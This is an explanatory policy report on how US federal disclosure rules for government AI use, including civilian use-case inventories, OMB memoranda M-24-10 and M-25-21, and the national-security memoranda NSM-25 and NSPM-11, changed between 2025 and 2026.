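# How the Trump administration changed transparency rules for national-security AI, 2025–2026

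## The rules before 2025 and the orders of January 2025

How much a US federal agency must disclose about its use of artificial intelligence (AI) depends mainly on which agency runs the system and what the system is for. Civilian agencies compile a yearly list of the ways they use AI, called an AI use case inventory. They send it to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues binding instructions to federal agencies, and post a public version. Military and intelligence agencies have been largely exempt from this process since it began. Presidential memoranda govern much of their AI, and their reports under those memoranda go mostly to other officials rather than to the public.

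Donald Trump's second administration, which took office on 20 January 2025, rewrote both sets of rules. OMB replaced its instructions to civilian agencies in April 2025. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, rescinded and replaced President Biden's memorandum on national-security AI. The administration also removed members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a five-seat federal body that reviews counterterrorism programs. The effect of these changes depends on what agencies had to disclose before them, which was less than a reader of the later arguments might assume.

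On inauguration day, a civilian department such as Agriculture or Homeland Security generally had to publish a yearly inventory of its AI uses, leaving out whatever was too sensitive to release. Neither the Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War, nor the intelligence community (the US intelligence agencies and offices listed in 50 U.S.C. 3003) had such a duty under statute. Biden's memorandum of October 2024, NSM-25, covered AI inside a "national security system", whichever agency ran it. According to the law firm Covington, the Framework issued with the memorandum required agencies to send the President's national security adviser a yearly list of their high-impact uses, broadly those that weigh heavily in decisions with serious consequences.

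### What counts as a national security system

The definition of "national security system" determines which rules apply. It is in 44 U.S.C. 3552(b)(6), part of the law on federal information security, and CustomsMobile's *Definitions* reproduces the current wording online. The definition covers any information system that an agency uses or operates, or that a contractor runs on its behalf, if the system meets at least one of six tests. A system qualifies if it involves intelligence activities, cryptologic activities related to national security, the command and control of military forces, or equipment that is an integral part of a weapon. It also qualifies if it is critical to the direct fulfillment of military or intelligence missions, or if the rules for classified information protect it at all times.

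The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, turned these tests into a checklist of six yes-or-no questions in *Guideline for Identifying an Information System as a National Security System* (Barker, 2003). A single yes makes a system a national security system. The software that steers a missile qualifies because it is part of a weapon. An ordinary army payroll system does not, because the statute excludes routine administrative and business applications such as payroll, finance, logistics and personnel management.

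That exclusion limits only the test for mission-critical systems, so a payroll system that the government keeps classified at all times is still a national security system. Logistics software may or may not be excluded, because Barker does not treat a system as routine when deployed forces depend on it to carry out their mission. An existing system can also become a national security system if the manager of a military mission decides that the mission has come to depend on it, and it stops being one when the dependence ends.

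Each agency makes these decisions about its own systems. Under the guideline, the agency head designates an official to make them, and the agency may use a different checklist if it keeps to the statutory definition. If a system's owner and a mission's manager disagree about whether the system is critical, either can take the dispute to OMB and to the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body. The guideline provides no comparable way for people outside government to challenge an agency's decision.

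Agencies still seem to find it hard to decide which systems count as national security systems. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), a June 2026 policy on cybersecurity, orders every agency to keep an inventory of its national security systems and make it available to the director of the National Security Agency. This inventory lists information systems for internal use and is separate from the public lists of AI uses. The memorandum also sets up a working group to "deconflict" how civilian agencies classify their systems. For cybersecurity purposes, it adds two further statutory provisions to the definition of a national security system, which makes the definition somewhat wider than the one used for AI.

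### Where the public inventories come from

Those public lists go back to Trump's first term. On 3 December 2020 he issued Executive Order 13960 on trustworthy AI in the federal government, which appears in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Title 40—Public Buildings, Property, and Works*. The order was based on the premise that AI adoption would depend heavily on public trust. It set nine principles for AI outside defense and national security, including transparency toward Congress and the public. A council of agency chief information officers had 60 days to decide the format of the lists. Each agency then had 180 days to list its current and planned "non-classified and non-sensitive" uses of AI, and had to do so again every year. Agencies had to publish their lists within 120 days of completing them, as far as the rules protecting privacy, law enforcement and national security allowed.

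The order excluded security work in several overlapping ways. It did not cover the Department of Defense, agencies and components whose functions lie wholly within the intelligence community, or AI used "in whole or in part" in defense or national security systems. A system counted as one of these if it met the statutory definition "or as determined by the agency". On a plain reading, a civilian department could therefore exclude a system by its own determination, whatever the result of the six-question checklist. The order also excluded AI research and everyday commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors.

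Two years later Congress put the inventories into statute with the Advancing American AI Act, which became law on 23 December 2022 as part of the annual defense authorization act. Section 7225(a) directs the head of OMB to require every agency to maintain an inventory of its current and planned AI uses, share it with other agencies, and make it available to the public. Agencies have to share and publish the inventory only as far as is "practicable" and consistent with the laws and policies that protect sensitive information. An agency can therefore lawfully publish a much shorter inventory than the complete one it keeps.

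The Act has two exemptions for security agencies. Section 7225(d) exempts the Pentagon from the inventory duty but not from the rest of the Act: "Nothing in this section shall apply to the Department of Defense." Section 7228 exempts every element of the intelligence community from the entire Act. The Act has no exemption for national security systems as such. Read alone, it would require the State Department to inventory a national security system run outside the department's intelligence bureau, though the department could leave the entry out of the public version. Executive Order 13960 would have left the same system out of the inventory altogether.

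The statutory duty is temporary. Section 7225(a) gave OMB up to 60 days after enactment to impose it, and it runs "continuously thereafter for a period of 5 years", with no calendar date. The five years end on 23 December 2027 if counted from enactment, or on 21 February 2028 if counted from the end of the 60 days. The later date fits the word "thereafter" better, and Congress explicitly set other provisions of the Act to expire five years after enactment. Unless Congress extends the duty, the public inventories will soon be required only by an executive order and OMB's instructions, both of which a president can withdraw without Congress's approval.

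The inventories that the new administration inherited were already patchy, even for the civilian agencies that clearly had to produce them. In December 2023, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, counted about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI in the inventories. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the auditors also found incomplete and inaccurate entries. They made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies on meeting federal AI requirements, and agencies had carried out four of them by July 2025.

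### Two tracks under Executive Order 14110

Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, called for separate documents on civilian and national-security AI. OMB issued the civilian guidance as memorandum M-24-10 in March 2024. Section 10.1(i) of the order excluded AI used as a component of a national security system from that initial guidance. Section 4.8 directed White House national security officials to prepare the security memorandum for the President. This became NSM-25, published as the White House's *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which opens by stating that it fulfills section 4.8.

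The split drew objections while M-24-10 was still a draft. OMB took comments for about a month in late 2023, received 208 written submissions, and answered them on 28 March 2024 in its *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). Several commenters thought the definition of a national security system was too broad. They worried that an agency could cite a trivial security purpose to escape the guidance, including for AI in law enforcement and immigration, where a mistake can deprive people of their rights. Some urged OMB to explicitly cover "dual-use" systems, meaning those that serve both security and ordinary purposes or that civilian and intelligence agencies share. Others wanted no exemption for the Defense Department or the intelligence community.

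OMB acknowledged the concern but changed nothing, mainly for legal reasons. Executive Order 14110 had reserved national security systems (NSS) for the other memorandum, so OMB said "it would be inappropriate to include NSS within its scope". For Defense and the intelligence community, it pointed to the exemptions Congress had written into the Advancing American AI Act. These answers are sound as far as they go, because an office acting under a president's order can hardly ignore the order's limits, and it cannot use a statute to impose duties on agencies that the statute exempts.

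The rest of the reply is weaker. OMB assured commenters that agencies do not make such a designation lightly, because federal law limits the grounds for it and other policies then impose strict controls on the system. But the commenters were worried that agencies would stretch those grounds, and the agencies themselves apply them. The two policies OMB named, National Security Directive 42 and National Security Memorandum 8, dealt with the security of government systems and did not require agencies to tell the public what AI in those systems does. NSPM-12 rescinded both in June 2026. OMB summarized the question about dual-use systems but did not specifically answer it.

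Some commenters argued that OMB should not direct agencies to publish their inventories, because the lists could help hostile actors. OMB rejected this argument, noting that agencies already have procedures for deciding what to release or withhold, and that these can take account of how an adversary might use the information.

### The orders of January 2025

Trump had promised during the transition to rescind Executive Order 14110, and he did so on his first day in office through Executive Order 14148. Three days later, on 23 January, he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. Its stated reasons are brief and general: the United States must develop AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", existing policies are barriers to innovation, and the government aims to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance"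 for the sake of human flourishing, the economy and national security. Counsel Stack's *Definitions*, a legal database's annotated copy of 15 U.S.C. 9401, includes the order's full text.

None of these reasons is about disclosure. The administration did not argue in the order that the inventories burdened agencies or exposed anything that should have stayed secret. In 2023, the commenters who feared that published lists would help hostile actors had made a more direct case against the inventories than the administration did in January 2025. Supporters of the order could still argue that any reporting duty takes time from people who might be deploying AI, and that an order against barriers covers it by implication. The officials carrying out the order would have to make that judgment.

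Section 5 required the President's science adviser, the special adviser for AI and crypto, and the national security adviser to immediately review everything agencies had done under Executive Order 14110 and identify anything that conflicted with the new policy or obstructed it. Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". If they could not do so immediately, they had to grant every exemption the existing rules allowed in the meantime. This could affect safeguards, because an agency could relax a requirement well before anyone formally repealed it.

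A separate paragraph gave OMB 60 days, until 24 March, to revise M-24-10 and a companion memorandum on buying AI, "as necessary", to fit the new policy. OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21 in April.

M-24-10 still needed revising after the order behind it was revoked, because it did not depend on that order alone. In its 2024 reply, OMB had also traced its authority to the AI in Government Act of 2020, which directs it to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI, and to the Advancing American AI Act. Both statutes remained in force, since a president can revoke an executive order alone but needs Congress to repeal a statute. The duty to keep inventories therefore survived 20 January, as did the exemptions for Defense and the intelligence community.

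Executive Order 13960 survived because Trump did not revoke it. GAO counted 94 AI requirements still in force in July 2025 that applied across the government or had government-wide implications, including the yearly inventory. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), which gives the instructions for the next round, cites the Act, Executive Order 13960 and M-25-21 as the basis for the reporting.

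NSM-25 was more exposed than the Act because a president could withdraw or replace it without Congress. Section 4.8 of the revoked Executive Order 14110 had called for the memorandum, but it was a presidential directive in its own right and remained in force after the order was revoked. Since its first section tied it to that order, it fell naturally within the review that Trump had just ordered. Between the election and the inauguration, Covington had written that it was unclear whether the new administration would rescind, replace or keep the memorandum. The firm saw some grounds for expecting continuity, because the first Trump administration had also issued AI principles for agencies. Executive Order 14179 left the question open, as it does not mention NSM-25.

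## The public AI inventories under the new OMB rules

OMB finished revising its guidance on 3 April 2025, ten days after the deadline in Executive Order 14179. The new memorandum, M-25-21, is titled *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). It replaced M-24-10, whose title was *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024). The two differ in tone, but agencies must still disclose much of what M-24-10 required, and several of the duties have the same wording in both.

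### What OMB kept and what it changed

| Subject | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly inventory | Agencies list each AI use individually, send the list to OMB and post a public version (section 3(a)(iv)) | Same duty, without the word "individually" (section 3(b)(v)) |
| Agencies exempt from listing uses | Defense Department and intelligence community | Same |
| AI in national security systems | Outside the memorandum (section 2(c)) | Outside the memorandum (section 1(c)) |
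| Uses left out of the inventories | Agencies publish aggregate figures (section 3(a)(v)) | No such duty |
| Uses that need extra safeguards | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI | "High-impact" AI |
| Waivers of safeguards | Report to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary (sections 5(a)(ii) and 5(c)(iii)) | Same (section 4(a)(ii)–(iv)) |
| People whom the AI affects | Notice, human review and a way to opt out, with exceptions (section 5(c)(iv)–(v)) | Human review and appeal "when appropriate" (section 4(b)(vi)) |

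A footnote in M-25-21 refers agencies to other policies for AI in national security systems, including the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and the intelligence community's AI ethics principles. The footnote does not mention NSM-25, which was still in force.

Waivers work much as they did before. A waiver is a written decision by an agency's chief AI officer to exempt a particular AI use from a required safeguard, such as testing before deployment. Under both memoranda, the officer must find that the safeguard would increase the overall risk to people's safety or rights, or that it would be "an unacceptable impediment" to essential work. The wording of this test is identical in both, so any loosening would have to come from how agencies apply it. Clara Langevin of the Federation of American Scientists, a science-policy group, nevertheless calls the new test broader and more permissive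 in *Who Governs Government AI?* (2026).

Langevin's comparison is stronger on what agencies must tell the people their AI affects. M-24-10 required agencies to notify people who used a service that relied on AI and was likely to affect them. Agencies also had to tell people when AI led to a decision against them, such as a denial of benefits. M-25-21 requires neither notice. Even under M-24-10, the subject of a security investigation would rarely have received these notices, because the memo made them subject to the laws that protect sensitive information.

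The new "high-impact" category covers AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions with significant effects on rights, safety and certain other interests. M-24-10 already used that phrase. Both M-24-10 and M-25-21 also list purposes for which they presume that AI needs the extra safeguards. The list in M-25-21 includes identifying criminal suspects, monitoring social media for law enforcement, and assessing the risk posed by foreign nationals who want to enter the country. Under M-24-10, using AI for a listed purpose was enough to trigger the presumption. M-25-21 also requires the AI to be a principal basis for the decision, so an agency can argue that the presumption doesn't cover a tool that only gives investigators leads.

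OMB also made the presumption easier to overcome. Under M-24-10, only the chief AI officer could set it aside, and had to rely on a documented risk assessment and report the decision to OMB within 30 days. M-25-21 lets "an appropriate agency official" decide and notify the chief AI officer in writing. Both memoranda require agencies to publish a summary of each decision, but OMB's instructions for 2025 explain only how to publish waivers.

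The White House emphasized speed and cost when it announced the changes. Lynne Parker, of the White House science office, said they would remove "unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions" and let agencies work more efficiently. Greg Barbaccia, of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer, blamed bureaucracy and outdated procurement for "a widening gap" in the government's adoption of AI. The White House also promised strong protections for privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. Neither official criticized the inventories. Parker had played a major role in creating them during Trump's first term, according to FedScoop's *Trump White House issues internal federal guidance on AI reporting*.

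Langevin accepts that OMB may have given agencies more discretion because it wanted to speed up adoption, but she worries that they will use it unevenly. Homeland Security has established offices to review its riskier AI, while a small agency that supervises offenders in Washington, D.C., was still working out its procedures. She adds that inconsistent compliance is an old problem, citing 2023 research that found nearly half of federal agencies had failed to publish required inventories.

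### The figures on military AI

The main loss of transparency about the Pentagon's AI was section 3(a)(v) of M-24-10, which covered AI uses that agencies did not have to list individually, such as the Pentagon's own and those that other agencies could not lawfully share. Agencies still had to publish aggregate figures on these uses every year, including how many affected rights or safety and whether those met the required safeguards. The figures would have shown the public roughly how many AI systems the Pentagon had and whether the number was growing, but not what any particular system did.

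OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) confirmed that agencies had to report the figures to the public as well as to OMB, and it again named the Defense Department. Agencies had to enter their figures in an OMB form, but the guidance's section on that form did not specify where or how the public would see them.

The duty also applied only to AI within the scope of M-24-10, which excluded national security systems, and the 2024 guidance excluded the intelligence community as well. The figures would therefore have covered AI in places such as military hospitals and routine personnel offices, but not AI that helps select targets or analyze intercepted messages.

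Around the end of 2024, the Department of Defense said in its *Statement on DoD's Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use* that Congress had exempted it from the inventory, but that it was keeping an internal one and had begun with "an initial list". It was also identifying uses that might affect rights or safety, and working with other agencies to bring AI in approved medical devices into compliance. The department said it had no waivers to report and was not then planning any. It expected to verify by 10 January that it was on course to comply, and promised updates on its AI website.

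The statement contains no figures on the department's AI uses, and it is unclear whether any followed. The public may therefore have lost only a right to information it had never received. OMB dropped the duty after one reporting round, before anyone could tell whether the Pentagon would comply regularly. Neither M-25-21 nor the announcement explains the decision.

The Pentagon must still disclose waivers for its ordinary AI, because M-25-21 exempts only the intelligence community from that duty. An agency with no waivers must publish that fact, as the Pentagon did under the old rule. The department does not appear to have published a waiver summary, or a statement that it has no waivers, since M-25-21 took effect. It also does not seem to have published a plan for complying with the memorandum. A table of agency plans kept by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to the government,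 lists the department's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 but no compliance plan. The table may well be incomplete, so this is weak evidence that the plan does not exist.

### The instructions for 2025

OMB circulated its instructions for the 2025 inventories inside the government on 27 June 2025, and FedScoop obtained a copy. Agencies originally had to publish by 2 December. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that OMB postponed this deadline because of a 43-day government shutdown. The final version, *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting*, gave agencies until 22 December 2025 to send their inventories to OMB and until 28 January 2026 to publish them. Summaries of waivers were due on 3 April 2026. Agencies also had until then to put the required safeguards in place for their high-impact AI or stop using it.

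For most uses, the form covers the problem the AI is meant to solve, what it produces, the project's stage, and whether it uses personal information held by the agency. It also has fields for the vendor's name and a link to any published privacy assessment. If a high-impact use is fully deployed, the agency must answer further questions about safeguards, such as whether it has tested the AI, whether the AI has had an independent review, and whether people can appeal.

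The inventory form is shorter than the one for 2024. According to FedScoop, OMB removed questions about whether people are told they are dealing with AI, whether they can opt out, whether the tool can act without human intervention, and whether it performs significantly worse for some demographic groups. OMB also removed contract identification numbers, which makes it harder to match an entry with federal spending records.

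Agencies no longer have to describe every use of common commercial software. The guidance lists 20 such uses, including drafting documents, writing code and managing cybersecurity, which an agency can report collectively unless the use is high-impact. OMB considered it "impracticable" to ask for a separate entry each time an office uses such a tool. This is the clearest reason OMB gave for reducing what the inventories contain, and it is reasonable for software that sorts email. But "managing or implementing security controls" is a much broader category that could cover systems of real interest to the public.

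An agency may leave an AI use out of the public version if publishing it would conflict with law or government-wide policy. The guidance gives the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act as an example. If only some details are sensitive, the agency must publish the rest. It may not withhold a use merely because the public never interacts with it, or to avoid embarrassment or hide inefficiency, lawbreaking or administrative error.

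OMB took this ban almost word for word from its 2024 guidance but left out a sentence requiring agencies to justify each use they withheld. Many agencies still gave a reason. One provision would still have revealed something about withheld uses, because it requires an agency that waives safeguards for them to publish how many uses have a waiver and how many safeguards it waived for each.

Outsiders have little means of enforcing these requirements because M-25-21 explicitly creates no rights for the public. Compliance therefore depends mostly on OMB and the agencies' own officials. OMB also sets the inventory's scope and questions through its instructions, so it can change the 2026 round without amending the memorandum.

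### What agencies disclosed

Agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the increase over 2024 at 69%. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives 105%, but compares the new total with an early 2024 count of 1,757. OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) gives a final count of 2,133 for that year.

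Part of the growth came from changes in reporting. NASA's list went from 18 uses to 425, and a spokeswoman told FedScoop that this was mainly because the agency had started to include research uses it had previously excluded. Without NASA, the total still rose by about half. The inventories also leave out some civilian AI. Brookings notes that they do not cover the work of the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting initiative.

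Agencies classed 445 of the uses (12%) as high-impact. In 2024 they had flagged 351 (16%) as affecting rights or safety. Brookings matched more than 1,000 entries across the two years by agency and name to see whether the new category had changed decisions about particular systems. Of the matched uses that agencies had flagged in 2024, 175 kept the designation and 32 lost it. Nine of the 32 were Justice Department law-enforcement uses, and the downgraded group included machine learning that helps FBI field offices prioritize threats. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency said this was because the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision.

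Another 110 uses in the 2025 inventory fall within the listed sensitive purposes, but agencies decided they were not high-impact. Valerie Wirtschafter, who carried out the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop that the "principal basis" test was "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, said the test could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. She argued that AI often informs a human decision, and that it is easier to establish whether the AI played a part than whether it was a principal basis. Both memoranda use the test, so her objection also partly applies to the policy she worked on.

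The Justice and Homeland Security inventories come closest to security work, although both departments' intelligence offices are exempt. Justice listed 314 AI uses, up from 240, but the number flagged for extra safeguards fell from 124 to 114. Homeland Security's list grew from 183 to 238, and the number flagged rose from 34 to 55. Law enforcement accounted for 54% of Justice's entries and 36% of Homeland Security's. The FBI alone listed 50 uses, up from 19, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*. Nine of those 50 were high-impact, including facial recognition.

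The uses that agencies withheld are harder to count. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a tally built from OMB's data, shows 24 withheld entries, 15 of them from NASA and none from Justice or Homeland Security. But FEDagent reported that Justice acknowledged its inventory was incomplete because of restrictions on sharing information, so some of its uses are apparently missing from the public file. M-24-10 would have required the department to publish aggregate figures on uses it could not share, but under M-25-21 readers cannot tell how many it left out.

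The entries on safeguards have large gaps. More than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lack at least some of the required information, according to Brookings. AI Analytics finds that only 16 of the 445 high-impact uses report an established appeal process, but the 445 include projects still in development, for which agencies did not have to answer the question. A blank answer also does not prove that the safeguard is missing. Friedler told FedScoop that Veterans Affairs, which had published more about its risk management in 2024, may be taking the same care as before, but that she had less confidence in it without the details.

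Public information on waivers is sparse. Neither Brookings nor the press coverage of OMB's data gives a government-wide total. In the compliance plans that Langevin examined, the Labor Department and the offender-supervision agency did not expect to issue any waivers, while Homeland Security and the General Services Administration did not disclose whether they had any.

Some agencies posted their inventories late. The Environmental Protection Agency first posted its *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) on 10 February 2026, nearly two weeks after the deadline, and revised it in April and May. Several other agencies added details or removed high-impact labels around the April deadline for safeguards, so an inventory's contents can depend on when it was downloaded.

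Agencies also filed late under Biden. On 17 December 2024, a day after that year's deadline, OMB had data from 37 agencies, but not from Justice. By 23 January 2025, Justice and three other agencies had filed, and the number of AI uses flagged as needing extra safeguards had risen from 227 to 351. Justice's submission accounted for the entire rise. For several weeks, the government's consolidated list had therefore omitted about a third of these uses, including all of the FBI's.

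### How an entry can disappear

Even a short entry can show which companies supply an agency and for what purpose. The 2025 inventories mention Anthropic's AI model Claude 25 times, mostly at the State Department and Health and Human Services, according to GovExec. These entries gave outsiders some idea of what would be affected when the administration ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's software, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The inventories contain nothing comparable about the military's use of Claude. The public learned from Wall Street Journal reporting, cited by Brookings, that the Defense Department had used the model to help with the attack on Venezuela and the capture of Nicolás Maduro.

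An FBI entry shows how easily such information can be lost. In its 2023 inventory, the bureau disclosed that it used Amazon Rekognition, commercial software that analyzes images and video and can recognize faces. FedScoop counts this disclosure among the surprises in the inventories. The Justice Department's 2024 inventory had no such entry.

OMB's rules for 2024 required agencies to keep discontinued uses on the list and mark them as no longer in use, so stopping use of the software would not by itself have justified removing the entry. Agencies could delete an entry that no longer met the criteria for inclusion, for example because the AI had become part of a national security system, and could withhold one if publishing it would break the law or government policy. The public record does not show whether the FBI stopped using the software, relied on one of these exceptions, or made a mistake.

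The 2025 rules make such disappearances somewhat harder to trace. Agencies now have to list a discontinued use in only one more inventory before dropping it. As in 2024, they may also remove the identification numbers that would let a reader follow an entry from year to year. If the FBI had withheld the Rekognition entry as too sensitive, section 3(a)(v) of M-24-10 would at least have required the Justice Department to include it in a published total. If the department had reclassified the software as part of a national security system, neither memorandum would have required it to publish anything about it.

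## The national security memorandum and its replacement

NSM-25 and its companion document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, governed AI in national security systems from October 2024 to June 2026. The Framework bound the Departments of Defense, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, State, Treasury and Commerce, the intelligence community, and any other agency that used AI in a national security system. By its terms, every federal use of AI fell under either the Framework or M-24-10 "and its successor policies".

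### What the Framework required

Each entry in the yearly inventory for the national security adviser had to describe a high-impact use, its purpose and expected benefits, its risks, and how the agency was managing those risks. Agencies did not have to publish any version of the inventory.

The Framework treated AI as high-impact if its output was a principal basis for a decision that could create or worsen significant risks to, among other things, national security, human rights or privacy. It also presumed that AI was high-impact if it "controls or significantly influences" certain activities, such as identifying people in real time from biometrics for military or police action, or classifying someone as a suspected terrorist. A tool that only gave analysts leads could meet that test, but might not meet the narrower one in M-25-21, which OMB later wrote for civilian systems. On this point,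 the rules for secret systems were stricter. A separate Pentagon directive covered AI in autonomous weapons.

The public was to receive much less information than the national security adviser. Agencies could add categories of prohibited or high-impact AI to the Framework's lists but had to publish the additions, with classified annexes where necessary. The Secretary of Defense, the Director of National Intelligence and, "as appropriate", other department heads had to publish each year how many waivers their organizations had granted and how many were still active. Each agency's privacy and civil liberties officer, or another oversight official, had to report at least once a year on their oversight of AI, and the agency had to publish that report as far as secrecy rules and other laws allowed.

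These documents would have revealed little about particular systems. An agency that added no categories had nothing to publish, and the total number of waivers would not have shown which systems lacked which safeguards. But if the number of active waivers had risen, Congress and the public would at least have known that agencies were using high-impact AI without some of the normal checks.

Senior officials would have learned far more. When a chief AI officer waived a safeguard, the department head and the national security adviser had to receive the justification and supporting evidence within three days. Agencies had 30 days to tell OMB about a waiver for civilian AI. A waiver under the Framework lasted up to a year, and the officer could renew it. The grounds for a waiver were slightly wider than for civilian AI, because an officer could also cite "exceptionally grave damage to national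 security". Privacy officers had to describe every waiver in the reports a 2007 law already required from them, as far as protecting intelligence sources allowed.

It is unclear whether any agency published a waiver total, a list of added categories or an oversight report under these rules. The Framework set no date for the first of them, so outsiders could not point to a missed deadline. It also let department heads decide the timing of the inventories.

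### Sixteen months without a decision

In *The National Security Memo on AI*, a January post for the Institute for Law & AI, Shaw (2025) wrote that Trump could formally repeal all or part of NSM-25, or informally direct the heads of security agencies to stop carrying out some of its provisions. Shaw expected the provisions on bias and discrimination to be dropped first, and thought those on testing might survive because they imposed no duties on private companies.

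An informal instruction would have been the worst of these options for transparency, because NSM-25 would have stayed formally in force while agencies ignored it. It is not known whether Trump gave one. Agencies may also have had formal grounds to relax the Framework, since Executive Order 14179 told them to grant every available exemption while officials reviewed Biden's AI policies.

OMB created a further difficulty when it replaced M-24-10 on 3 April 2025. The Framework had taken part of its high-impact list from an appendix to M-24-10, which it applied to activities that took place in the United States, had a bearing on immigration, or affected "U.S. persons", a legal term that includes permanent residents as well as citizens. OMB withdrew that appendix 19 days before agencies had to start applying the Framework's safeguards to their high-impact AI on 22 April. Shaw had predicted that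 repealing M-24-10 would effectively remove these uses from the Framework. The Framework's text left this unclear, because it mentioned "successor policies" when it divided AI between the two sets of rules, but not in the high-impact list itself.

M-25-21 does not mention NSM-25 in its footnote on national security systems and does not explain the omission. The most likely reason is that the White House had not decided what to do with NSM-25, and a reference to it would have looked like an endorsement.

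Specialists outside the government were also unsure. A week after OMB issued M-25-21, Brianna Rosen, the host of Just Security's *Trump's AI Strategy Takes Shape*, described NSM-25 as "still in place for now". Rosen's guest, Joshua Geltzer, a former legal adviser to Biden's National Security Council, presumed that the review Trump had ordered in January covered NSM-25, and said that policy on national-security AI was in "wait and see mode".

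It is unclear whether agencies began to apply the safeguards on 22 April. The inventories and waiver notices that would have shown this went to the national security adviser. By June 2026, Marco Rubio was both acting adviser and Secretary of State, according to Horizon's career guide *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* One of the inventories he was due to receive would therefore have come from his own department.

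The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 left NSM-25 in place. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Arms Control Today), presents the plan as an argument for winning a race with China by leaving AI companies alone, and quotes its call to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers that hinder the private sector". That call concerned rules for companies and did not directly address what military and intelligence agencies should disclose about their own AI.

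### NSPM-11 and the case for it

On 5 June 2026, Trump rescinded and replaced NSM-25 "and associated guidance" through section 3(f) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The section does not name the Framework, but "associated guidance" almost certainly includes it, because the Framework existed to carry out section 4.2 of NSM-25. It is less clear whether the phrase also covers the policies that individual agencies wrote under NSM-25. Section 3(e) directs agencies to update their policies after the new guidance comes out, which suggests that the existing policies remain in force until then.

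| Subject | The Framework (October 2024) | NSPM-11 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of high-impact AI | Yearly, to the national security adviser | None in the text; section 3(c) orders a policy with "reporting requirements" |
| Prohibited uses | Nine, including inferring someone's religion or politics from biometrics alone | Three: censoring free speech, embedding ideological bias, and unauthorized or unlawful surveillance |
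| Categories that agencies add | Public lists, with classified annexes where necessary | No requirement |
| Waivers of safeguards | Notice to the adviser within three days; public yearly totals | No requirement |
| Oversight reports | At least yearly, and public as far as secrecy allows | No requirement |
| Officials responsible | Agency heads, chief AI officers, AI governance boards and oversight officials | Commanders, directors and agency heads |

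The accountability pillar, section 2(d), makes commanders and agency heads responsible for ensuring that AI use respects civil liberties, the Constitution and privacy law. They answer to their superiors and, through the President, to voters. The White House presents this as an "unbroken chain of command and accountability" that begins with the democratic process. But voters can hold a president to account for military AI only if they know how the military uses it, and section 2(d) does not require anyone to tell them. The one specific reporting duty in NSPM-11 requires agencies to tell two White House officials when they keep a contractor that they would otherwise have to drop for repeatedly acting against the memorandum's policies.

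The administration's main argument for replacing NSM-25 is that it slowed AI adoption. NSPM-11 blames previous administrations for "undue bureaucracy". The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* calls NSM-25 outdated and claims it burdened adoption with "ideological mandates" and made the military dangerously dependent on single vendors.

The Framework did create work for agencies. Before using high-impact AI, an agency had to assess its risks, test it in realistic conditions and, where relevant, check whether it performed worse for some demographic groups. Where practicable, someone who had not helped develop the system also had to evaluate it. Chief AI officers had to promote "equity and inclusion" in how their agencies governed AI, a requirement that the White House probably considers ideological. The complaint about vendors is harder to connect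 to the Framework, which had no rule favoring a single supplier. Experts interviewed for Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* traced the new memorandum's provisions on suppliers to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

Neither NSPM-11 nor the fact sheet gives an example of a system that NSM-25 delayed, and neither attributes delays to the reports that agencies had to publish. The fact sheet also says that in May 2026 the Department of War announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to deploy their products on its classified networks. NSM-25 was still in force then, so either it allowed rapid adoption or the department was not following it closely.

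Under NSPM-11, a classified annex is also due within 90 days. NSM-25 had a classified annex too, so this form of secrecy is not new. The White House (2024) said the earlier annex covered countering adversaries' use of AI, among other things. The new one is to address "sensitive national security issues", a description too vague to show whether it contains rules for US agencies' own use of AI.

### The policy due in September 2026

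Most of what agencies must now report depends on a policy that NSPM-11 ordered. Section 3(c) gave OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue this policy on the governance of AI in national security systems. It must contain "implementation and reporting requirements" and should "maximize consistency" with the rules for other systems, such as M-25-21, "to the extent appropriate".

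Section 3(c) does not specify what agencies must report, who should receive the reports, or whether the public may see the reports or the policy. Other parts of NSPM-11 do anticipate publication. Officials must submit a joint strategy on AI risk for White House review "prior to publication", and must do the same with methods for testing AI, "where appropriate".

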